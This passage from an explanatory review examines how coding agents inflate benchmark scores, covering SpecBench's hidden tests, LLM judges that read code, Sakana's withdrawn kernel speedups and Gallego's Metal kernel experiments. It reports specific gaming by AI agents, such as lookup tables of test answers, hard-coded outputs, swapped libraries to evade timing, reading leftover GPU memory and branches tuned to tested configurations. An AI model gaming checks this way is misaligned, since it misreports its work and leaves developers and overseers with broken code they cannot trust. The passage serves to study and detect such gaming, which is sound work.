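These studies changed how the field reports its results. *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020) notes that before 2015 researchers mostly counted patches that passed all the tests. They now call such patches "plausible" and reserve "correct" for those that do what the developers intended. *The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* (2026) argues that the gap between plausible and correct patches can never close entirely, because a test suite specifies only part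 of what a program should do. That seems right in principle, but Smith and colleagues' results show that the size of the gap depends a good deal on the tests.

### SpecBench's hidden tests

Language models can write almost any code a human might, so they can produce correct repairs that were out of GenProg's reach. But test suites still supply most of the scores. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, takes reported problems from real software projects and runs tests on each agent's patch. The Darwin Gödel Machine has also used it as its selection score. Gabor and colleagues mention that some agents on SWE-bench looked up future commits, the changes developers made after the version the agent was supposed to repair.

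Agents now also build whole programs from a description, and developers have no time to read everything the agents write. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a passed test suite can mislead these developers. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for a simple data format, with about 1,500 lines in the reference solution, to an operating system kernel with 110,000 lines.

1. The agent receives a written specification, some starter code and a visible test suite, with 59 tests on average. Each test checks one feature. For a database, one test might select rows, another join two tables and a third group the results.
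2. The agent writes code, runs the visible tests and revises, while an outer search loop decides which version to develop further.
3. The researchers run a hidden test suite on the final program, with 93 tests on average. These tests combine features, for instance in a single query that joins two tables, groups the rows and filters the groups.
4. They subtract the hidden pass rate from the visible one. A program that passes 98% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones has a gap of 38 points.

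The hidden tests are meant to check only behaviour that the specification covers. The researchers supply a reference program for every task that passes both suites, which shows that a perfect score is possible.

Zhao and colleagues ran about 2,000 searches with the coding agents Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, using several different language models in OpenCode. Nearly all of the agents scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. For Claude Code running Anthropic's Opus 4.6, the gap between visible and hidden scores was 43 to 48 points under each of three search strategies.

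The gap tends to grow with the size of the program. Zhao and colleagues fitted a line to the 90th percentile of the gap, the level that only one run in ten exceeds, and found that it rises by about 27 points (28 in their abstract) for every tenfold increase in code size. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. However, the fit is loose, and size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

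Program size may not be the cause of the published trend, because the longer programs also have fewer visible tests for their length. The short tasks have 53 visible tests on average and the long ones 54, although the long programs have nine times as much code, so the number of visible tests per thousand lines falls from about ten to just over one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the connections between features multiply faster than the tests do, and in their benchmark the number of tests barely grows. A long program with proportionally more tests might do much better.

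Stronger models had smaller gaps between their scores on the visible and hidden tests, though even the strongest had some gap. Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by their results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, and found that weaker models did about as well as stronger ones on the visible tests but clearly worse on the hidden ones. Gabor and colleagues saw a similar decline in gaming as Anthropic's reasoning models became more capable, but they point out that the test problems stayed the same. The more capable models may still game harder tasks.

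### What longer search does to the gap

In SpecBench, the gap did not reliably shrink as the search went on, as it should have if agents merely needed more time to turn a rough first version into a working system. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and the gaps at the 90th percentile often grew. A strategy that always kept the version with the best visible score held the typical gap roughly level, but for Codex it produced the largest gap of the three.

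Selection can make matters worse. In one run, Codex was writing a compiler for the programming language C within AIDE, a loop that searches a tree of candidate programs. At one point it wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it used the stored-answers trick from the sorting example, this time on a realistic task. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table and wrote a program that looks up each input in the table. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and AIDE chose it over the real compiler because it scored higher.

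Zhao and colleagues include an earlier version of the same project as an appendix, which shows how the results changed with search length. Three language models optimised 43 GPU kernels for 100 steps each. The public score was the speed of the kernel on its own, and the private score was the speed of training a whole model with the kernel built in. The share of tasks with a public gain exceeded the share with a private gain by 26 percentage points after 10 steps and by 58 after 100.

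The researchers label every public gain without a private one as reward hacking, which is too broad. A kernel that takes up 2% of training time could become twice as fast and speed up training by only 1%, which may be too little to measure reliably. The growing difference is still a problem for anyone who relies on the public score, because much of what the later steps added did not improve training.

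### Does the gap measure gaming?

In SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues also equate the difference between the two pass rates with reward hacking, and call it the reward hacking gap. They reason that the specification and the visible tests contain everything an honest agent needs to pass the hidden tests, so a gap must come from optimising the score at the expense of the task. The conclusion doesn't follow, because an agent can have the necessary information and still be unable to do the work.

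Tests that combine features are also harder to pass than tests of single features. Suppose an honest programmer writes a database in which each feature works in 95% of situations, and failures in different features are independent. Tests of single features will pass about 95% of the time, but tests that need four features will pass 81% of the time (0.95⁴), and tests that need ten will pass 60% of the time. Even without gaming, the gap is 14 points for four features and 35 for ten.

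This arithmetic can't explain all of SpecBench's results, since many agents passed almost every visible test and still failed most of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues' inspection of the code explains those cases better. In one database, an agent had written separate routines for joining, grouping and filtering, and each passed its own tests. But the routines shared no record of which columns existed, so grouping could not find a column that a join had just added. The program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues say that this was not deliberate. They found that deliberate exploits were rare, and traced far more of the gaps between visible and hidden scores to features that did not work together or to unusual cases that the program mishandled.

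The best evidence in Zhao and colleagues' paper against their label of "reward hacking" is a compiler that nobody optimised for SpecBench. Opus 4.6 wrote its 186,000 lines under human supervision. Its developers tested it with a different suite, of more than 900 C programs, which it passes in full. On SpecBench it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. It handles valid programs well but accepts many invalid ones that a compiler should reject, such as those that call a function with too many arguments. The suite used in its development contains no invalid programs. Zhao and colleagues count this gap as reward hacking too, but "incomplete" describes the compiler better, because SpecBench's visible tests played no part in its development and so can't have been gamed.

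The size of the compiler's gap also depends on which hidden tests the researchers included. Of the 299 hidden tests, 61 check that the compiler rejects invalid code, and without them the gap would almost vanish. Another 150 come from the suite that guided the compiler's development. If it passes all of these, it passes only about two thirds of the other hidden tests, and without those 150 the gap would roughly double.

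A gap of zero does not prove that a program is genuine either. Some searches on the compiler task ended with a gap of zero because the resulting program did not work at all. The genuine compiler AIDE discarded had a gap of 10 points, which was smaller than the gap for the far better compiler written under supervision.

The gap is better understood as a measure of how much the visible score overstates the program's quality. This matters because a broken database harms the customer whatever the agent intended. But the gap doesn't show whether the agent wrote a lookup table or routines that don't work together, and these problems need different repairs.

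Zhao and colleagues tried to close the gap by adding tests of combined features to the visible suite. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task, rose by 25 on the C compiler, and barely changed on several others. The database task has only 11 hidden tests, so its improvement amounts to about three of them. They explain the mixed results by suggesting that extra tests help an agent that could already do the work but had no signal that it was needed. If they are right, some of the failures had to do with ability, which makes it hard to call the whole gap reward hacking.

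### Judges that read the code

Telling gaming from honest failure requires reading the program itself. Gabor and colleagues tested whether a language model can do this. They gave agents 154 difficult programming-contest problems, each in a folder with a file for the solution, the visible tests and the script that runs them. The agents could read and change everything in the folder. The researchers held out 30% of the tests, up to ten per problem, and compared three detectors: the held-out tests, a check for changes to the test files, and a language model that read the problem and the submitted code. People reviewed the programs that any detector flagged.

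Gaming was rare on the 145 problems with sound tests. Codex, then running GPT-5, wrote answers to specific tests into its program on 0.7% of these problems. Claude Code, running the older Sonnet 4 model, did so on 2.1%, and Google's Gemini CLI on none. Claude Code also submitted what the researchers call heuristic solutions on about a fifth of the problems, such as a program that solves small cases properly but returns a fixed guess for large ones.

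On the other nine problems, the tests were faulty. Some accepted only one answer where several were valid, and others broke the rules of the problem. The three agents hard-coded answers on four, three and two of these nine problems. The sample is tiny, but the pattern makes sense because an agent could hardly pass some of them without cheating. A test that rejects correct programs understates an agent's ability, and in a search loop it would also give an advantage to candidates that cheat.

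The held-out tests were a mediocre detector. Fourteen programs passed all the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Seven had gamed the score, three used heuristics, and the other four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Three more heuristic solutions passed the held-out tests, because the problem's tests rarely included the inputs they fail on. Some programs that contained stored answers failed even the visible tests, so comparing pass rates would not have flagged them.

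The language model did better. On problems with sound tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and, as far as the researchers could tell, missed nothing. GPT-4.1, an older model, made no errors. Gabor and colleagues conclude that held-out tests added little, but their hidden tests were a random sample from the same collection as the visible ones. Hidden tests designed to differ from the visible ones, as SpecBench's are, can catch more. In the clear-cut cases, the random sample still stopped every program that passed the visible tests through gaming, except one that was correct even though the agent had tampered with the test script.

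There are also reasons to be careful about the judge. The comparison rests on only 12 gamed programs, and contest solutions are short. Gabor and colleagues report that others found judges much less accurate on SWE-bench, where the code is longer and the aims more complicated. Zhao and colleagues cite a collection of 517 agent transcripts, covering 54 types of exploit, in which GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of the exploits.

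GSO, a benchmark where agents must make real software run faster, has nevertheless added a judge to its scoring. A patch succeeds if the software still works correctly and the patch achieves at least 95% of a human expert's speed-up. In *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them*, Shetty and Jain (2025) describe adding GPT-5 as a reviewer. It receives the tests, the expert's patch, the agent's patch and a list of criteria. It judges the agent's patch several times, and the majority verdict counts.

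By this count, an average of 30% of the agents' attempts were hacks. Correctness tests caught some of them, but 18% of all attempts were hacks that passed these tests. For OpenAI's o3 model, this share reached 30%. Most of the hacks that passed did not achieve the required speed-up, which left between 1% and 5% of attempts as hacks that met the full standard for success. All these figures depend on how accurately the judge detects hacks. Shetty and Jain checked hundreds of the detected hacks by hand, which would reveal false alarms but not hacks the judge missed.

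Their examples cover most of the ways a speed score can fail. In one, o3 added a start-up file that made Python load a different copy of the numerical library NumPy, so the evaluator never timed the code the agent was supposed to improve. GPT-5 replaced the exponential function with a table of 65,536 precomputed values for a single number format and left it as slow as before for all others, which is close to fingerprinting. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 had to check whether a list of row numbers was consecutive, but looked only at the first, middle and last, so its program returns rows 0 to 4 when asked for rows 0, 1, 2, 7 and 4. A Gemini model sped up a data library by deleting the step that lets users save certain objects to disk. No test tried to save one, so the deletion went unnoticed, as GenProg's had.

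Shetty and Jain's judge reviews finished patches. A search loop could also consult a judge while it runs, and Zhao and colleagues tried a version of this in their earlier experiments. After each improvement in the public score, the model reviewed its own search history for signs of gaming, and the loop added any warning to the next prompts. On the kernel tasks, the share of results that improved the public score but not the private one fell from 78.5% to 59.1%. On ten algorithm problems, it rose from 44.1% to 64.8%, though with so few problems the rise may be partly chance. But the warnings didn't change the score, so the loop kept selecting whatever scored highest in public.

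## The AI CUDA Engineer and its false speedups

An evaluator scores a GPU kernel by checking its output and measuring its speed, and a fault in either step can produce a high score. Such faults matter for self-improvement because kernels do nearly all the arithmetic in training and running a language model. In *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, roughly estimates that optimised kernels save at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year worldwide. METR adds that faster kernels let companies train larger models on the hardware they already have.

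Few people can write good kernels. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) mention in *Kevin* that engineers took two years to produce an efficient version of FlashAttention, a kernel central to modern language models, for Nvidia's Hopper GPUs. Clark (2025) expects in *Import AI 401* that the gains from automated kernel writing will compound over successive generations of AI systems.

### Sakana's claim and its withdrawal

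KernelBench, a benchmark from Stanford, is the usual test for this work. Each task is to write a faster kernel with the same output as a short program in PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks. The 250 main tasks range from single operations, such as multiplying two matrices, to short sequences of operations and whole networks. The evaluator runs both programs on random numbers and checks that their outputs agree to within 0.01. It then divides PyTorch's running time by the kernel's, so a kernel that takes half as long has a speedup of 2.

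In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer (CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs). The company claimed that the system produced kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as plain PyTorch, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system works.

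1. A language model rewrites the PyTorch program as a plain function with all its parameters listed.
2. A language model translates the function into a CUDA kernel. If the kernel fails to compile or gives the wrong output, the model receives a summary of the error and tries again.
3. The search loop starts from this kernel. Each prompt shows up to five correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, and several language models write four new ones. The evaluator checks and times them.
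4. An archive stores the successful kernels and supplies them as examples for related tasks.

The archive makes a faulty evaluator more damaging, because a false success on one task can become a model for the next.

The typical speedups in the report were modest. The system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of the 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52x on those and 1.34x on all 250. Only a few operations reached 50x or more, but the headlines featured these extreme values. News coverage also described the system as speeding up AI training by up to 100x, although the report covered only inference, which means running finished models.

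Sakana published its kernels, so outsiders could test them. One user measured a threefold slowdown where Sakana had claimed a speedup, according to *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, a news report republished by Kowatek. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, blamed a subtle bug and said Sakana should have stopped to think when two runs of its benchmark gave wildly different results.

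Sakana admitted the fault within about two days of the report. In a statement preserved in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, it thanked a reader called @main_horse for testing the kernels and said the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. David Ha, the chief executive, then gave a preliminary estimate that the true gain would be "closer to the 10% to 100% level", or a speedup of 1.1 to 2 times, as quoted from Nikkei Asia in Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*.

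### How a kernel can pass without computing anything

Six days before Sakana's report, METR had described a fault of this kind in its own KernelBench experiments. One result was far too fast, and METR concluded that the kernel had probably read the reference program's answer from memory.

1. The evaluator runs the PyTorch program, which writes the correct answer into a block of GPU memory.
2. The evaluator keeps a copy for comparison and releases the block without erasing it.
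3. The candidate kernel asks for an empty block of the same size for its output, and receives the one that PyTorch has just released.
4. The kernel returns the block unchanged. The answer is correct and the running time is close to zero.

A kernel with a bug that stops it from writing its output would pass in the same way, so the search can find this trick by accident. Hidden test inputs wouldn't prevent this, because the PyTorch program leaves the correct answer in memory for every input. The evaluator has to run the candidate first or overwrite the memory between the two runs.

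Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists several other tricks. A GPU can process several queues of work, known as streams, and a kernel that computes on one stream while the evaluator times another appears much faster than it is. METR discarded 17 solutions that used streams because it could not time them reliably. Other programs contain a CUDA kernel but never call it, and get the answer from an existing library instead. Their output and running time may be genuine, but they are not evidence of the model's ability to write kernels.

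A flawed score does more damage when it is also used to train the model that proposes kernels. Baronio and colleagues used KernelBench speedups as the reward for training a language model, and found that it could earn reward by copying the PyTorch program instead of writing a kernel. They added strict rules to reject such answers. A much smaller model that they tried first also gamed the score and failed to learn the task. When they tried rewarding kernels just for compiling, the model produced kernels that compiled but gave wrong answers.

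### What remained after the correction

Some KernelBench tasks rewarded useless kernels even when the evaluator worked as intended. METR removed 45 of the 250 tasks for such flaws. Sakana put the number at about 40 in a later paper, and the Stanford lab put it at 43. In some tasks every correct output lay between −0.01 and 0.01. Since the evaluator tolerated errors of 0.01, a kernel that returned only zeros would pass. In others the output hardly depended on the input. One example is the average of a softmax, an operation that turns a list of numbers into positive shares that sum to 1. The average of *n* such shares is always 1/*n*, so a kernel can return that constant without reading the numbers.

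In September 2025 Sakana's researchers published a revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun et al., 2025). They ran a newer version of their system on the 200 simpler KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13x, which fell to 1.49x when they excluded tasks with exploitable flaws. These figures describe the newer system, so they don't show how many of the February kernels had false speedups.

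The paper reports false speedups of 50x to 120x on single tasks and shows two of the kernels responsible. Both exploit weaknesses in the task rather than in the correctness check.

The first multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. The PyTorch program carried out a full matrix multiplication, so almost all of its multiplications were by zero. The kernel multiplied each row by the matching diagonal entry instead and ran 51 times as fast. This method is sensible and gives the right answer for any input, but an engineer could have got most of the speedup by rewriting the PyTorch program in one line.

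In the second task, a long calculation ended with a softmax over a single number. The softmax of a single number is always 1, so the earlier steps didn't affect the output. The kernel used this constant and ran 124 times as fast. It was correct, but the speedup wasn't useful because the result was already known.

A few such results can dominate an average. Speedups of 51 and 124 add almost 0.9 to an ordinary mean over 200 tasks. METR uses the geometric mean, which multiplies the n speedups and takes the nth root. With this method, a single speedup of 124 among 200 tasks raises the result by only about 2.4%. The median in Sakana's first report was similarly insensitive to extremes, which may be why its 1.52 was close to the corrected average of 1.49, although the two figures cover different tasks and systems.

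The corrected average also depends on what counts as a flaw. Lange and colleagues list nearly 90 of the 200 tasks as compromised, about twice as many as METR removed from a larger set. Roughly 60 of these were listed only because a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, judged the PyTorch program to be wasteful, so a stricter or more lenient judge would have produced a different average.

METR's results are better evidence that some of the gains were real. On a filtered and extended set of tasks, METR's own search loop reached a geometric mean speedup of 2.01 by taking the best kernel from several language models. METR calculated that optimising a program with OpenAI's o3-mini would pay for itself after 27 hours of use on one H100, a powerful Nvidia GPU. However, the measured speedup could not fall below 1, because METR used the original program whenever every kernel was slower. METR also compared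 its kernels with simple PyTorch code, and its agents never matched the sophistication of the best kernels by human experts.

### Repairing the benchmark

KernelBench v0.1 and Sakana's own replacement, robust-kbench, address different parts of the problem.

The Stanford lab first changed the tasks. It moved or replaced operations that made outputs constant, including a softmax placed after an average. It also changed networks that carried information from one run to the next, so that they now receive it as an explicit input. These changes stop kernels from passing by using a constant or state saved from an earlier run. Robust-kbench drops flawed tasks and lowers the permitted error from 0.01 to 0.00001, so that a kernel can no longer pass by returning zeros when the correct outputs are small.

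Many of the original tasks were also too short to time properly. Starting a kernel takes a few microseconds, and dozens of tasks took little longer than that, so the measured time was a poor measure of the kernel's quality. The lab enlarged the inputs until most tasks took between 1 and 15 milliseconds. One simple operation went from 0.013 milliseconds to almost 7 milliseconds.

Testing a kernel only on random inputs from a single bell curve can miss errors, such as a failure on unusually large numbers. KernelBench v0.1 can draw inputs from several distributions, some with heavy tails and some with only positive values, but its tasks still use the bell curve by default.

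Robust-kbench varies the initial parameters of each network and the size of its input, so a kernel can't pass if it is correct only for one set of parameters or one size. For example, one task tests a layer with 128 inputs and 10 outputs, and then a layer with 4,096 of each.

To reduce noise, Lange and colleagues ran each kernel 25 times as a warm-up and averaged the times of the next 2,000 runs. They also repeated the measurements with several timing methods, which guards against speedups that appear under only one method. The size of the speedups varied between methods, but the overall pattern was the same.

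Training a network also requires a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. Robust-kbench tests kernels for this step, so that faster inference isn't mistaken for faster training. The backward gains were small compared with the earlier claims of hundredfold faster training. On an H100, the four kernels ran at 0.97, 1.14, 1.19 and 1.20 times the speed of ordinary PyTorch.

The last addition is a set of three language-model verifiers that check each candidate kernel before it runs on a GPU. One predicts whether the kernel will compile, another whether it will use memory correctly, and the third whether its output will be numerically correct. The loop generates eight kernels per round and runs GPU tests on the four with the most favourable predictions.

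The verifiers were 82%, 80% and 73% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Each figure comes from only 30 kernels, so its standard error is 7 or 8 points. Lange and colleagues also used an automatic search to improve the verifiers' prompts on those same kernels, which probably inflated the figures, though they report that the prompts also worked on about 20 new kernels. In forward passes, the verifiers raised the share of valid kernels from 55–70% to 80–85%. They are useful for saving GPU time, but the researchers tuned them to find ordinary errors, so their accuracies do not measure how well they would detect gaming.

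None of these repairs fully prevents overfitting. Robust-kbench checks correctness on several input sizes, but Lange and colleagues' search optimised speed on only one size. On new sizes, kernels for two simple operations lost some of their speed advantage, while a kernel for a larger block of an image classifier kept it. Gallego's kernels for Apple's GPUs have the same weakness because they were tuned to the tested configurations.

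The choice of baseline also remains a problem. PyTorch can run a program as written or compile it first, and neither method is always faster, so a fair comparison uses the faster one as the baseline. One robust-kbench kernel, for a standard measure of classification error, was almost 25 times as fast as the compiled version but slightly slower than the uncompiled one. The AI company Turing reports that when Meta retested KernelBench with a stronger baseline and hidden types of input, the best model's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, meaning its kernels were on average slower than the code they were meant to replace.

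### What the hardware allows

The Stanford lab recommends calculating the shortest time in which the GPU could do the work and rejecting any kernel that appears to be faster. An engineer can apply this check without knowing the trick involved.

A kernel that replaces every negative number in a 4096×4096 matrix with zero must read about 16.8 million numbers and write as many back. At 32 bits each, the numbers take up 67 MB, so the kernel moves about 134 MB in total. An H100 can move at most 3.35 terabytes per second to and from its main memory, so the operation takes at least about 40 microseconds. If PyTorch takes 60 microseconds, no kernel that does the whole operation can have a speedup above 1.5. A speedup of 100 would mean a time of 0.6 microseconds, about 67 times faster than the memory can move the data.

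For operations with more arithmetic, the engineer also divides the number of calculations by the GPU's peak rate, then uses the longer of this time and the time needed to move the data. The Stanford lab gives the example of multiplying two 4096×4096 matrices of 16-bit numbers. Moving the data takes at least 29 microseconds and the arithmetic takes at least 138, so the operation can't finish in less than 138 microseconds.

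The memory limit assumes that the data comes from main memory. A small matrix may still be in the GPU's faster cache from the previous run, so a legitimate kernel can beat the limit. The evaluator therefore has to use large inputs or clear the cache between runs.

Passing the check proves little, because a kernel that skips a third of its work may still be slower than the limit. The check also can't detect a poor baseline, as the diagonal matrix task shows. For a 4096×4096 matrix, the efficient kernel moves the same 134 MB and needs at least 40 microseconds. The baseline's full multiplication takes at least 2 milliseconds in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on an H100, so a speedup of 51 is physically plausible.

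In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues describe kernel-writing competitions in which the evaluator's code was public. Exploits ranging from manipulated timers to physically impossible scores got through the existing checks, so the researchers added another layer.

A huge speedup is not proof of cheating, however. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports both genuine and false ones from the same project. In early runs, agents working on a mixture-of-experts kernel sometimes achieved speedups of more than 1,000 times. The evaluator was timing each kernel repeatedly on the same input, stored at the same memory address. An agent had added a cache keyed to that address, so the kernel did the work once and then returned the stored output. The output was correct, but the speedup would disappear once the inputs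 changed. The researchers then banned such caches in every agent's instructions, and required separate timings for first and repeated runs wherever a cache had a legitimate use.

The same project reports a 1,101-fold speedup that the researchers consider real. The kernel picks the 2,048 most relevant tokens (pieces of text) from a text. If the text has no more than 2,048 tokens, the kernel can return all of them without calculating anything, while the PyTorch program it was compared with does the full calculation. Of the 128 test cases, 69 were that short. The shortcut is valid for any short text, so it isn't gaming, but the speedup depends heavily on how many short texts the test contains. The existing FlashInfer library was already 52 times as fast as the PyTorch program, so the new kernel is about 21 times as fast as code that people actually use.

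No person on the project reviewed the kernels, so the claim depends on the evaluator and on whether the agents followed the rules. Outside tests did confirm that the mixture-of-experts kernel is faster than FlashInfer's. The researchers measured it as 1.97 times as fast, and the organisers of a public contest measured 1.71 times.

### Do faster kernels make faster programs?

A genuine speedup in one kernel may still make little difference to the program that uses it. The corrected average speedup in Sakana's paper is 1.49. At that speedup, an operation must take up about 14% of the program's running time to make the whole program 5% faster.

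*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, measured how often a higher score carries over to more realistic tests. It covers three language models in five agent configurations, with thousands of search runs. The agents saw only their scores on a public set of proxy tasks, while the researchers also tested the resulting code on a held-out set meant to represent real use. On KernelBench, 73.8% of the optimisations improved the proxy score without improving the held-out score. The figure was 46.8% on ALE-Bench, a set of difficult optimisation problems from programming contests.

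The study calls all these cases reward hacking. That label is too broad, as it is when Zhao and colleagues apply it to SpecBench's gap, because it also covers kernels written without cheating whose gains did not carry over to the held-out tasks. The 73.8% therefore measures how often a higher kernel score failed to bring a gain in those tasks, not how often agents cheated.

On ALE-Bench, the agent's program is the whole product, so a real improvement can't go unnoticed in a larger system, as an improvement to a kernel can. If a gain doesn't carry over to the held-out evaluation, it must come from noise, overfitting or gaming. Almost half of the optimisations produced gains that didn't carry over.

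## Metal kernels tuned to the tested configurations

Gallego's experiment with kernels for Apple's GPUs is much smaller than the one on KernelBench, but it includes an explanation for every gain that failed to carry over. The 73.8% failure rate on KernelBench doesn't show why the individual failures happened.

The experiment uses two sets of tasks in Metal, Apple's language for GPU programs. Gallego's *Metal-Sci* (2026) introduced ten from scientific computing, such as simulating heat flow, gravity and magnetism. Gallego later added twelve from cryptography. Many of these are used in zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Language models have probably seen very little Metal code in either field, so they can't simply recall a good kernel.

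Gallego uses the simple loop that keeps one kernel at a time. During the search, the evaluator runs each new kernel on three configurations, which are particular choices of settings such as input size. The task description asks for a general kernel that reads these settings when it runs. The search score is the geometric mean of the three speeds, each as a fraction of the hardware's limit, or zero if any output is wrong. The model has this formula and receives each kernel's speed and correctness on the three configurations before it writes the next version. Gallego tests only the final kernel on a fourth, hidden configuration.

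Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 worked on the tasks separately and completed 65 searches. Most searches ran for 10 to 15 rounds, and those on one task ran for 25. No prompt included an instruction to game the score.

### The 53 wins

Gallego counts a kernel as a win if it is at least 1.05 times as fast as the starting kernel on the tested configurations. A win transfers if the kernel is also correct and at least 1.05 times as fast on the hidden configuration. Of 53 wins, 16 (30%) did not transfer. The failure rate was similar for both task types, at 7 of 21 wins on the scientific tasks and 9 of 32 on the cryptographic ones. Opus and GPT-5.5 each produced six of the failures, and Gemini produced four.

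Of the 16 failures, two kernels gave wrong output, ten were slower than the starting kernel and four were about as fast. Eight of the ten slower kernels kept at least 88% of the starting speed, so the main loss was usually the expected speedup. Many of the successful kernels had large speedups that carried over in full to the hidden configurations. For example, Opus wrote a kernel for an elliptic curve calculation that reads all the curve's constants from its input. It was 2.70 times as fast as the starting kernel on the tested curve and 2.71 times as fast on a hidden one.

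| Task | Model | Speedup where tested | Speedup where hidden | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumcheck | Opus 4.7 | 8.14 | 0.90 | Tuned branch beside a neglected one |
| Fourier transform | GPT-5.5 | 2.95 | 0.23 | Tuned branches beside a neglected one |
| Carry-less multiplication | Opus 4.7 | 2.10 | 0.34 | Routine that suits only the tested mode |
| Lookup check | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.5 | Wrong output | Error in code that never ran |
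| Bucket filling | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.87 | 1.02 | Strategy fitted to the tested data |
| Wave simulation | Opus 4.7 | 1.26 | 1.00 | Hardware already at its limit |
| Keccak hashing | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.4 | 15.7 | Branch for a disclosed configuration |

The last row counts as a success, because the kernel passed the hidden test.

### Tuned and neglected branches

Gallego attributes nine of the 16 failures to fingerprinting that made the kernel fast in the configurations the evaluator measured but left it slow in others. His clearest example is sumcheck, a step in many zero-knowledge proofs that adds up products of numbers from *d* tables. Every tested configuration had a *d* of 2, and in the fourth round Opus added a branch that handles this case with three multiplications per pair of entries. Any other value of *d* goes through a general loop, and making that loop faster would not have improved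 the measured speed. The hidden configuration has a *d* of 3, so it runs the loop.

The models were open about tailoring their code to the benchmark. Opus described *d* = 2 as "the benchmark case", and GPT-5.5 justified a branch in a fluid simulation by noting that it already knew the benchmark's sizes. These remarks complicate Gallego's claim that selection pressure alone produces the gaming. Nobody told the models to game the score, but they had information about what it measured. Gallego reports no comparison with kernels that the same models wrote without a score to raise, so the experiment can't separate the effect of selection from the models' own tendency to write for the benchmark.

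A neglected branch can also be much slower than the code it replaces. GPT-5.5's kernel for the Fourier transform, which splits data into frequencies, has fast routines for sides of 32, 64 and 128, and uses a textbook method for any other size. At the hidden size of 256, that method needs 256 multiplications per output, while the starting kernel needs eight steps. Gallego estimates that this is about 32 times as much arithmetic, and the kernel ran at less than a quarter of the starting kernel's speed.

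Opus's kernel for carry-less multiplication, a kind of binary arithmetic, has no such branch. Opus rewrote a shared routine so that each thread (one of the GPU's many parallel workers) looks up values in a small table. In the tested mode, the compiled kernel contains three copies of this routine per thread and runs 2.10 times as fast as before. The hidden mode needs 15 copies, and their data no longer fits in the GPU's registers, its fastest storage. Some of it spills into slower memory, and the kernel runs at 0.34 times its original speed. The output is still correct, and a person reading the code would not see the problem.

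Gallego grades this kernel as fingerprinting too, because its speed depends on the configuration. That stretches the term, since the code doesn't detect anything. Overfitting is a better description, as it is for the sorting routine with blocks of 100.

For three searches, Gallego also ran the earlier kernels on the hidden configuration. The tested and hidden speeds behaved similarly until the harmful change entered the kernel. After that, the tested speed kept rising, while on the hidden configuration either the speed fell below its starting level or the output became wrong.

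### Code that never ran and data that changed

Two kernels failed because of errors in code that no tested configuration used. In one cryptographic task, the kernel checks that a list contains only values from a given table. The tested configurations all use one modulus, and the hidden configuration uses another. Gemini wrote code for both, but a constant of about nine billion in the code for the hidden modulus was off by 5. GPT-5.5 got the same constant right, and its kernel was 46 times as fast on the tested configurations and 27 times as fast on the hidden one.

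The other error was in a kernel by Opus that draws random samples. The kernel has routines for 8, 16 and 32 dimensions and uses the 32-dimension routine for any other number, so in the hidden case of 24 dimensions it processes 32 entries where the data has only 24. The resulting samples look plausible but have the wrong statistical spread.

Gallego counts both kernels as gamed. The mistake in Gemini's kernel looks more like an ordinary bug, since the speedup with the tested modulus was real and the code included a serious attempt to handle the other modulus. The search had no test that could have revealed the mistake.

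Another three kernels used a strategy that suited the tested data or sizes. In the bucket-filling task, the kernel sorts points into buckets and adds them up. The tested data spread the points evenly, so Gemini gave each bucket to a single worker. In the hidden data, about 38% of the points fall into one bucket, and its worker has to process them one after another while the others wait. Opus made a similar assumption, and its speedup fell from 8.36 to 1.18. That still counts as a transfer, even though the kernel lost most of its speedup.

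One of these failures was visible without a hidden test. Opus's kernel for the Ising model, a simulation of magnetism on a grid, was 4% slower than the starting kernel on both larger tested grids. The loop accepted it because of a large gain on the smallest grid, which must have been more than 50% to produce the reported average of 1.13. A rule that rejects any kernel with a clear loss on a tested configuration would have excluded this one.

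The remaining two failures were harmless. In the wave simulation, both the starting kernel and Opus's version reached 97% of the hardware's limit on the hidden grid, so no kernel could have been more than about 3% faster or met the 1.05 threshold. The other case, a transform used in cryptography, was running as fast as the memory allowed.

### Removing a disclosed test

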